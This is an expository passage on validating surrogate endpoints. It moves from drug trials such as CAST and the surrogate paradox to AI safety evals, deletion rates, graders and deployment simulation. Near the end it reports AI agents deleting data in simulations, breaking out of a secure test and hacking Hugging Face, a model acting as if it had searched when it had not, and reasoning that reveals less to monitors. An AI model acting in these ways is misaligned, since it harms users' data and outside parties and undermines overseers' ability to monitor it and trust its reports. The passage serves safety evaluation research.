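They applied this to a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men, who took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug lowered the log-odds of a heart attack or death from heart disease by 0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol levels one year into the trial, the remaining effect was 0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval, however, ran from 7% to 591%. (Values above 100% are possible because the adjusted effect can have the opposite sign.)

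The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. According to Freedman and colleagues, an effect of four standard errors would give a study up to a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, if the surrogate in fact explains all of it. For a coding agent whose deletion rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, reaching four standard errors takes about a million tasks per arm and about 150 deletions in total. With that much data, a company could judge the intervention from the deletions themselves and wouldn't need a surrogate.

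### Comparing the same patients under both treatments

Adjusting for a surrogate can also mislead, because the surrogate is a result of the treatment. Suppose the old agent attempts a deletion in 200 out of a million tasks. In 100 of them a backup always survives, and in the other 100 the attempt causes permanent loss 20% of the time. Safety training stops all the attempts in the first group and none in the second. The risk of permanent loss on each task is unchanged, but the loss rate among tasks with an attempt rises from 10% to 20%, which makes it look as if training made each attempt more dangerous.

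*Principal stratification*, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids this by comparing the same individuals under both treatments. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, one with the treatment and one without. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes the resulting test for a good surrogate. The treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate value would be the same either way, and some effect among those whose value would change.

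Frangakis and Rubin called a measurement a *principal surrogate* if the treatment has no effect on the outcome whenever it leaves the measurement unchanged. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that Frangakis and Rubin also wanted a surrogate to predict the outcome well in future studies. The agent example shows why prediction matters. Attempts meet the definition because training doesn't change the outcome on tasks where the agent still attempts a deletion. But training also halves the number of attempts without saving anyone's data.

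A doctor can never observe both potential values for one patient, but a developer can run both agents on copies of the same task and see where their attempts differ. The agents' outputs are partly random, so the developer would need several runs per task. It would also need to know which attempts cause permanent losses in live use.

### Evidence from many trials

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extended the single-trial methods of Prentice and of Freedman and colleagues. But a single trial gives only one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and that pair cannot show whether the next treatment will follow the same pattern. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and others proposed combining many trials and calculating two measures.

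The *individual-level R²* measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients. The *trial-level R²* measures how much of the variation across trials in treatment effects on the outcome is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. It is 1 if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 if the two effects have no linear relationship. A high trial-level R² is evidence of *trial-level surrogacy*.

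In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the treatment also improves the real outcome. Developers can use it to determine how large an improvement in the surrogate has to be, which they can't learn from an R². The threshold is high when the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the real outcome are weakly related. If it is larger than any effect a treatment could plausibly achieve, the surrogate is useless in practice, however well it correlates with the outcome among patients.

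### From drugs to language models

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this approach to products built on language models. A company such as Spotify, where Schultzberg works, tests a change offline with an *eval*, in which a grader scores the system's answers to a set of tasks. It can then run an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Schultzberg asks when the eval alone is enough and distinguishes four kinds of validity.

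| Level | What is compared | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single answers | The grader agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | Whole models | The eval ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one trial | The outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate |
| Trial | Interventions | Changes in the eval predict changes in the real outcome |

Developers usually check only the first two levels, but the decision to release a change depends on the last.

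Schultzberg proves that unit-level validity, which is Prentice's first criterion, neither implies trial-level validity nor follows from it. The proof consists of two examples. In the first, each intervention has its own values of δ and b, and

S = δZ + noise, Y = bS + noise.

The treatment affects the real outcome Y only through the surrogate S, so Prentice's criterion holds in every trial. In each trial, the treatment changes S by δ, which is 1 or 2 at random. Each unit of change in S changes Y by b = c/δ, where a fair coin toss sets c to +1 or −1. The treatment's effect on Y is therefore bδ = c. Someone who knows exactly how much the treatment improved the surrogate still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether it helped or harmed.

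In the second example,

S = δZ + noise, Y = δZ + separate noise.

Both effects equal δ, so the surrogate S perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome Y. But Prentice's criterion fails because S is only a noisy measure of δZ, so knowing the arm still helps to predict Y. A developer that has shown in one trial how attempted deletions lead to losses therefore cannot assume that the next intervention will have the same effect on losses for each attempt it prevents.

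### Correcting for noise

To estimate the trial-level R², a developer needs a record of past interventions with both effects measured. Each measured effect contains sampling noise. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, it adds to both variances but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the relationship looks weaker than it is. The R² in the data is approximately

κ_S × κ_Y × true R²,

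where κ is the share of the variance in the measured effects that comes from real differences between interventions.

Schultzberg gives the example of a customer-support agent. The eval effects have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1 (in squared percentage points), so the share of variance that is true is κ_S = 4/5 = 0.8. The effects on customers have true and noise variances of 0.09 each, so κ_Y = 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 would be observed as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a team might reject a useful eval.

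The correction subtracts the known noise from each variance. The squared covariance here is 0.216, so the uncorrected R² is 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24 and the corrected R² is 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6. In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and equal amounts of signal and noise, the corrected estimate was nearly right on average but typically off by about 0.17 in a single record. If both measurements come from the same user sessions, their errors may be correlated, which makes the correction overstate the surrogate's value. With an error correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate was 0.86 when the true R² was 0.6.

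The correction also cannot remove a grader's bias. In Schultzberg's example, the grader recognises 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new version has an unfamiliar style. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then looks like a decline of 0.25 points. A larger test would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

### Ship, test or kill

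Schultzberg uses the estimated relationship to decide how to handle each new change. The developer ships the change without an A/B test if the probability that it has no benefit or does harm is at most α, and drops it if the probability that it helps is at most α. All other changes go to an A/B test.

Assume that the true effects follow a two-dimensional bell curve and that the eval effect and the real effect tend to rise together. Let x be the measured eval effect, μ_S and μ_Y the average effects of past interventions, A the variance of measured eval effects (including noise), and C the covariance. The real effect then has mean μ_Y + (C/A)(x − μ_S) and variance v, which is the true variance of the real effects minus C²/A. The developer ships the change if x is at least

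μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) × A/C,

where z is 1.28 for α = 10%. This is the surrogate threshold effect.

For the support agent, μ_S is 0.5, μ_Y is 0.05, A is 5, C is 0.465 and v is 0.047, which gives a threshold of about 2.9 percentage points. The team ships changes that improve the eval by more than this (about 14% of changes), drops those that worsen it by more than 3.0 points (about 6%), and A/B tests the rest (about 80%). If R² were 0.3 instead of 0.6, fewer than 3% would ship.

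The error limit depends on the bell-curve assumption. In one simulation, a fifth of the interventions came from a hidden second group with a weaker link between eval and outcome. The estimated R² was about right for the whole set, but 26% of the shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, compared with the rule's limit of 10%.

Schultzberg tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of headline experiments. The analysis covered 183 headline replacements. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise (κ was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The threshold for shipping was an improvement of 134 points, but the largest possible was 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline.

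Clarity may predict clicks poorly because a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. We therefore can't infer much from this result about evals that measure something closer to the outcome. But it shows that a precise eval can be almost useless for predicting the effects of interventions, and that the rule can detect this if the developer has enough data on real outcomes.

### When nobody observes the real failure

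When the eval can't be trusted, Schultzberg's rule is to run a live test. That is safe when the worst result is a few lost clicks, but not when the test could permanently lose customers' data. The rule also limits how often a shipped change fails to help, but not how much damage the change does.

Validating the surrogate is even harder, because it takes many interventions with both endpoints observed. Suppose the company has tested 200 past interventions on the coding agent, each with 10,000 live tasks per arm. The average deletion rate is 10 per 100,000 tasks, and the interventions' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000. Each arm then has about one deletion, and κ_Y is only 0.043. Even with a perfectly measured surrogate, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as about 0.026. The noise correction would not help much, because it would subtract about 96% of the measured variance,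 and the remaining 4% would be smaller than the error in the measured variance.

The company would need to run about 222,000 tasks per arm, or 89 million in total, to raise κ_Y to 0.5. About 8,900 of those tasks would end in a real deletion. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every measured effect is zero, so R² is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

International guidelines for drug trials, which Molenberghs and colleagues quote, list three kinds of support for a surrogate: a plausible biological mechanism, studies showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which the treatment's effects on the surrogate correspond to its effects on the outcome. The last two require observations of the outcome, so a developer that has never seen the failure can rely only on the mechanism.

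Tail estimation can help test a surrogate against simulated failures. If importance sampling gives a precise rate of simulated data loss in each arm, the company can check whether an easier measurement predicts changes in that rate. But simulated data loss is also a surrogate, and the company would still have no direct evidence of how it relates to real losses.

### Validating on milder failures

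The company can instead validate its surrogate against a milder failure that it can tolerate, such as a live deletion that it can reverse from a backup. For each of many interventions, it would compare the change in attempted deletions on a dummy server with the change in recoverable deletions in live use. It would then have to argue that the relationship also holds for permanent losses.

Two strong links do not guarantee a strong relationship between the ends of the chain. Let r₁ be the correlation between effects on the surrogate and on mild failures, and r₂ the correlation between effects on mild and severe failures. The correlation between effects on the surrogate and on severe failures can be as low as

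r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

If both links have an R² of 0.6, this minimum correlation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which corresponds to an R² of 0.04. If both have an R² below 0.5, the correlation can be negative, so interventions that look better on the surrogate could tend to make severe failures more common. The company can measure only the first link.

The argument for the second link must therefore rest on how the failures happen. Interventions have to reduce mild and severe failures together, which is plausible if the same mistaken command causes both and a backup survives only by chance, but implausible if the worst losses have a separate cause, such as a script that also destroys the backups. The surrogate must also capture any new route to failure that an intervention creates. The company can partly test the argument on failures of intermediate severity. If the surrogate predicts changes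 in brief outages well but changes in day-long outages poorly, the company has reason to doubt its predictions for permanent losses.

The new intervention also has to resemble the earlier ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper and warns against pooling different classes of intervention to get more data. If one class scores higher than another on both the eval and the outcome, the pooled R² can reach 0.81 even when the eval has no predictive value within either class. A company that pooled prompt changes with full retraining could get a high R² this way and learn nothing about which prompt change to release.

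### When the users change

A surrogate validated on one group of users may fail on another. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) make two assumptions to transfer the evidence between groups. First, the treatment affects the surrogate in the same way for people with the same background characteristics, whichever group they are in. Second, people with the same characteristics and the same surrogate value have the same expected outcome. Under these assumptions, the groups may differ only in their mix of characteristics, which reweighting can correct for.

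One method combined measurements of premature infants' development up to age two to predict how an early support programme would affect their IQ at three. The actual effect in the trial was about 6.5 points, and the best version of the method was off by an average of 1.35 points. But this did not test the method on a new population, because the data for learning and testing came from a random split of the same trial.

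Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used separate trials in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. Their method finds the weakest relationship between surrogate and outcome compatible with the data, within a stated range of assumptions. It gives a score near zero when the data do not justify using the surrogate. They used the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years, and asked how well it would work in a trial of 255 patients with advanced kidney disease. The answer depended on which earlier trial they used.

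| Earlier trial | Patients | Surrogacy score | Predicted effect (directly measured: 1.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The largest trial gave the least support, even though the surrogate was the same measurement taken only six months earlier. The scores have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3, so some of the variation may be due to chance. The trials also tested different treatments, two drugs and the rest diets, so it is doubtful that similar patients would respond in the same way. Liu and colleagues stress that a score of zero does not prove a surrogate invalid.

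Their method also requires *overlap*, meaning the earlier trial must include every kind of patient in the new population. A company that validated its surrogate on its own staff's coding tasks could reweight those tasks to match its customers' mix of programming languages and access settings. But if some customers let the agent control their backups and no employee does, reweighting can't supply the missing cases. Both methods also need earlier data on the outcome itself, so the company could use them for recoverable deletions but not for a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

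## How can a surrogate improve while the real outcome gets worse?

In the 1980s, doctors had good reason to think that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save the lives of heart-attack survivors. Patients with irregular beats in the heart's lower chambers were almost four times as likely to die of heart complications, and many of them died suddenly. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these beats effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for severe cases before anyone had tested whether they helped patients live longer, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*).

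The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was designed to test this in heart-attack survivors. Its 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Each patient first took the drugs openly, and only those who responded could enter the main trial, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate in everyone who entered it. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

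In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms because too many patients were dying. The final counts after an average of ten months were as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) calls the difference in deaths highly significant. One year after randomisation, 90% of patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from arrhythmia in the interim results, compared with about 2.6-fold in the final counts. The moricizine arm continued until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it for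 the same reason.

Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common in both arms, so a trial that counted only these milder events would have shown no difference.

If the irregular beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have helped or harmed patients. The extra deaths mean that the drugs must also have done damage in some other way, which the investigators could not identify.

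### Causal patterns behind the failures

Fleming and DeMets describe several causal patterns that can make a surrogate misleading. In one, the surrogate accompanies the outcome without causing it. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) gives the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, pass the virus to their babies more often, because a high level of virus in the blood both lowers the count and makes transmission more likely. A drug that raised the CD4 count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby.

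Suppose badly organised folders cause both failed commands and data loss, so the coding agent's sessions with many failed commands end in data loss more often. Training the agent to type commands correctly would reduce failed commands but not data loss.

A surrogate can also cover only one of several causes of the outcome. In a Swedish trial of two whooping-cough vaccines, one vaccine produced more of two leading antibodies but prevented only 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. Fleming and Powers think the better vaccine probably worked partly through immune responses that these two antibodies did not reflect. The coding agent's confirmation step likewise did not cover the dangerous script.

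Even a surrogate on the main causal path can mislead if the tester measures it at the wrong time. After a heart attack, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored full blood flow within 60 minutes in 51% of patients, compared with 37% for alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, deaths within 30 days were slightly more common with reteplase (7.43% against 7.22%). Fleming and Powers point out that at 30 minutes, reteplase had restored full flow in fewer patients than alteplase (27% against 39%). A test of the coding agent could mislead in the same way if it ended before the final clean-up, when the agent is most likely to delete something.

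Sometimes an intervention works in a way the surrogate does not measure. Interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder, but had no detectable effect on their cells' ability to kill bacteria. The trial's designers had planned to measure only surrogates like this one, which would have led them to reject an effective treatment. Similarly, counting an AI's attempted deletions would not capture the benefit of better backups, which reduce permanent data loss but not the number of attempts.

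Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects the most plausible explanation for most failures. Sodium fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35% in women with osteoporosis, but it also made their bones brittle. Women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Across 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9% but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%.

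A surrogate can still be useful for comparing treatments that have side effects. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that if a cancer treatment's risk of fatal toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. The paper adds that this may fail if the treatments that improve the surrogate most are also the most toxic.

### The surrogate paradox

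*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the real outcome, yet the treatment makes the real outcome worse. The direction of the third effect therefore can't be predicted from the directions of the first two alone.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analysed how this can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates his conditions for avoiding it as three questions:

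1. Might the treatment harm patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate?
2. Might something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome?
3. Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the surrogate is less likely to mislead, though this is a judgement and not a statistical test.

A surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse if an intervention causes harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. Suppose a coding agent attempts 5,000 deletions per million tasks, and 2% of them cause permanent loss, for a total of 100 losses. Safety training halves the attempts, which prevents 50 losses. But the new agent also frees disk space by overwriting old files instead of deleting them, and the company does not count overwrites as attempted deletions. If the overwrites cause 70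 losses, the total rises to 120.

The paradox can also occur when every loss begins with an attempted deletion. In another invented case, training makes the agent more careful with routine clean-ups but more likely to delete old tables when it moves a database. The table gives figures per million tasks.

| Type of task | Attempts, old agent | Attempts, new agent | Share of attempts causing loss | Losses, old agent | Losses, new agent |
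|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clean-up | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 50 | 10 |
| Database move | 100 | 300 | 50% | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 5,100 | 1,300 | 2% before, 12% after | 100 | 160 |

Attempts fall by three quarters, but losses rise by 60% because training reduces attempts where they are mostly harmless and increases them where they are dangerous. Attempts still meet Frangakis and Rubin's definition of a principal surrogate, but Chen and colleagues showed that this definition and several others don't rule out the paradox.

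Three conditions together do rule it out. Let S be a surrogate for which higher values are worse, such as a severity score.

- The intervention does not increase the share of rollouts above any value of S.
- With the old agent, the risk of failure never falls as S rises.
- At every value of S, the new agent's risk of failure is no higher than the old agent's.

Let r(s) be the risk of failure when S = s, and P(s) the share of rollouts with that value. Then

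new failure rate = Σ r_new(s) P_new(s) ≤ Σ r_old(s) P_new(s) ≤ Σ r_old(s) P_old(s) = old failure rate.

The first inequality holds because the new agent is no riskier at any value of S. The second holds because the intervention moves rollouts only towards lower values of S, where the old agent's risk is no higher. In the database example, the first inequality fails because the risk per attempt rises from 2% to 12%. A lower average S would not guarantee the second inequality, because the average can fall while the most severe incidents become more common.

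*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary to rule out the paradox, so a violation does not prove that it has occurred. The paper also notes that researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measured the real outcome, and that the relationship between the surrogate and that outcome may be different in the next study.

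Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to change before the treatment became harmful. They generate many altered versions of the relationship found in an earlier study. For each version, they use the new study's surrogate values to calculate the treatment's effect on the real outcome. If small alterations often make the calculated effect harmful, the surrogate is poor protection against the paradox. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) develops this approach for cases with several earlier trials.

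The company could do a simple version by hand. If attempts fall to about a quarter, losses can rise only if the remaining attempts become more than about four times as dangerous, or if the agent starts losing data without a recorded attempt. In the database example, the risk per attempt rises about sixfold. The company would have to judge whether an increase that large is plausible, for instance by checking which types of task the remaining attempts come from.

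### When the grader is less accurate on one arm

Measurement error can also make the surrogate appear to improve. Suppose an intervention raises the true failure rate from 4% to 6%, but the grader catches 90% of failures without the intervention and only 50% with it. The measured failure rate then falls from 3.6% to 3.0%, and the intervention looks beneficial.

Schultzberg derives a general formula for this error. In terms of failures, let p be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the grader detects, and f the share of harmless rollouts that it wrongly flags, with 0 for the old arm and 1 for the new. The measured difference is

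(d₀ − f₀)(p₁ − p₀) + (d₁ − d₀)p₁ + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − p₁).

If the grader is equally accurate on both arms, the last two terms are zero. The measured difference is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign, as long as the grader flags failures more often than harmless rollouts. In the example, the first term is +1.8 percentage points and the second is −2.4, which gives the misleading fall of 0.6 points.

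For rare failures, the last term can matter most because nearly all rollouts are harmless. The company's grader wrongly flags about 100 of 100,000 harmless tasks, and the old agent causes 10 real deletions. Suppose training doubles the deletions to 20 but also makes the agent's ordinary commands look less suspicious, so false alarms fall to 80. Even if the grader flags every deletion, total flags fall from 110 to 100.

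Schultzberg names self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own output, as one known cause of unequal accuracy. Training an agent against its grader can also cause it. Medical treatments can interfere with detection too. Fleming and DeMets worried about a trial that used biopsies as the surrogate when testing whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Finasteride shrinks the prostate and changes the blood marker that doctors use to decide who needs a biopsy, so it could alter the number of cancers found without preventing any.

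Schultzberg recommends correcting for unequal accuracy by having people label samples from both arms and estimating the grader's accuracy on each. With detection rates of 90% and 50%, the company could divide each arm's measured failure rate by its detection rate to recover the true 4% and 6%. If it tests the grader with planted failures instead, those for the new arm must look like the new agent's failures. Reusing the old agent's transcripts would give a detection rate of 90% for both arms and leave the error uncorrected.

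A grader can also agree perfectly with the wrong labels. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that a detector with a perfect score on a proxy label can have any score on the behaviour of interest, unless there are further assumptions about how the two are related. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that even accurate predictions can fail as surrogates. They consider a model that learns from untreated patients to predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers could apply it to recordings from before and after a treatment and use the change in predicted risk as a surrogate. This works only if the treatment's effects on heart failure show up in the recordings and the recordings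 predict risk the same way after treatment as in untreated patients. Researchers cannot test whether this holds without observing outcomes in treated patients.

A model trained to predict data loss from the old agent's transcripts would have the same weakness. It might be very accurate for the old agent and still rate the new agent's habit of overwriting files as safe. Dean and colleagues can correct such errors, but they need a small number of observed outcomes to do so.

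### Surrogates that have held up

These failures have made many people in medicine sceptical of surrogates. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* describes an online survey in which respondents generally agreed that there are valid reasons to use surrogates, but did not consider the accepted surrogates for heart and kidney disease valid.

Some surrogates have predicted real benefits, so rejecting all of them would go too far. In trials, low-dose diuretics lowered blood pressure and also reduced strokes and heart attacks. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for these drugs but not for newer types, whose side effects might cancel the benefit. By 2012, Fleming and Powers listed blood pressure as a validated surrogate for several classes of drug.

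Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 large HIV trials. CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. As a surrogate, CD4 counts therefore matched the clinical result in only nine trials. Fleming and Powers consider the amount of virus in the blood a better surrogate. They rate a large and lasting reduction as "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit in some settings, but they do not class the measure as validated.

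A surrogate can also be valid for one outcome but not another. Fleming and Powers accept HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, for predicting diabetes damage to small blood vessels. They do not list it for heart disease, where drugs that lower blood sugar have had different effects. Jardiance won approval because it lowered blood sugar, and Hsiao and colleagues note that a later trial found fewer cardiovascular deaths. Rosiglitazone also lowers blood sugar, but the later analysis of its trials found more cardiovascular events.

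The surrogates that held up had evidence from trials that also measured the real outcome. Fleming and Powers accept them only for particular diseases and classes of treatment, and only with strong evidence that the risks from unintended effects are acceptable. One entry on their list that is especially relevant to the coding agent is HIV infection, which they accept as a surrogate in prevention trials if the intervention makes people less likely to become infected but doesn't change how the disease progresses or how infectious people are once infected.

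By the same reasoning, attempted deletions are a better surrogate when an intervention only blocks some attempts and does not change what happens after the others. Removing the agent's permission to delete certain folders comes fairly close to this, although the company would still need to check whether the agent finds another way to remove the files. Retraining the whole model can change which files the agent tries to delete, how it deletes them and whether it leaves the backups intact, so a fall in attempts after retraining is much weaker evidence that fewer customers will lose their data.

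## How well do AI safety tests predict behaviour after release?

Before a language model is released, most of the evidence that it is safe comes from surrogates. This table lists four that developers commonly use, each of which predicts real harm only if a certain assumption holds.

| Surrogate | What testers count | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates on harmful prompts | Harmful requests that the model answers | Real users send similar requests, and the answers help them do harm |
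| Attempted actions in simulated workplaces | Unapproved payments, leaks and deletions | The agent acts the same way in a real workplace |
| Proxy tasks for dangerous capabilities | Success on a safe task that resembles a dangerous one | Success carries over to the dangerous task |
| Flags on written reasoning | Signs of misconduct in the text a model writes before acting | The reasoning reveals what the model is doing |

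Refusal rates usually come from prompts that testers chose for their difficulty. OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often users send such requests. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on the hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The estimated failure rate is therefore about 7 per 100,000 queries for hateful requests and 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. Both estimates assume that real requests are as hard to refuse as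 those in the benchmark.

In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, agents face ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But when OpenAI added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the agent when to ask for approval, the rate was 0.0% for both models. The test was then more realistic, but it no longer showed which model was less likely to destroy data.

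A model's behaviour in one simulation can also be a poor forecast of its behaviour in another, even when both test the same kind of misconduct. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test with very hard hacking tasks and a tempting target that was off limits. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra different simulated hacking tasks, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

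Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on a project with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Participants' opinions cannot replace a control group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, and with the model alone.

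Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a way to validate a proxy. Researchers would first show that the proxy predicts performance on other, similar safe tasks, with an R² above 0.25, for instance, and only then extend the result to the dangerous task. An R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and extending the result still relies on the dangerous task resembling the safe ones.

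Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal intentions that its actions alone would not. However, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Less revealing reasoning could explain why Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, where the monitor judged the models' reasoning. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol, Astra may have misbehaved just as often. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognisable even without the reasoning, so the monitor is less likely to have missed deletions than subtle deception.

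### Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues tested whether a surrogate predicts behaviour after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their method, *deployment simulation*, replays past conversations in the same way as OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks. The new model answers randomly chosen user messages from recent conversations, and a grader checks each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about a tool's results. The share of replies flagged in each category is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

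Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind to the outcome despite coming after the release. The team analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

A developer comparing two versions mainly wants to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the 13 of these changes where OpenAI also had challenging prompts, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts were right 7 times (54%).

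Three of the six wrong predictions from the prompts were about extremist content. None of the models failed on any extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change each time, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. When both arms of a comparison show no failures, the test can't detect a difference between their failure rates.

The sample is only thirteen cases. In five of them, the simulation was right and the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.063 for this result, but it assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same release.

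Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between the forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of category and release. Much of this correlation comes from lasting differences between categories. For example, made-up facts are always far more common than extremist content. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the real rates. The previous model's rates correlate almost as well with the real rates, at about 0.87.

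### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate stays the same as in the last release (p = 0.66), although the team had predicted it would be. It had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, made up of 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot know before a release which rates will change that much, so it cannot use the simulation for those categories alone.

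The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected a large improvement, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages then came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference in how the two systems generated replies, and has since fixed it.

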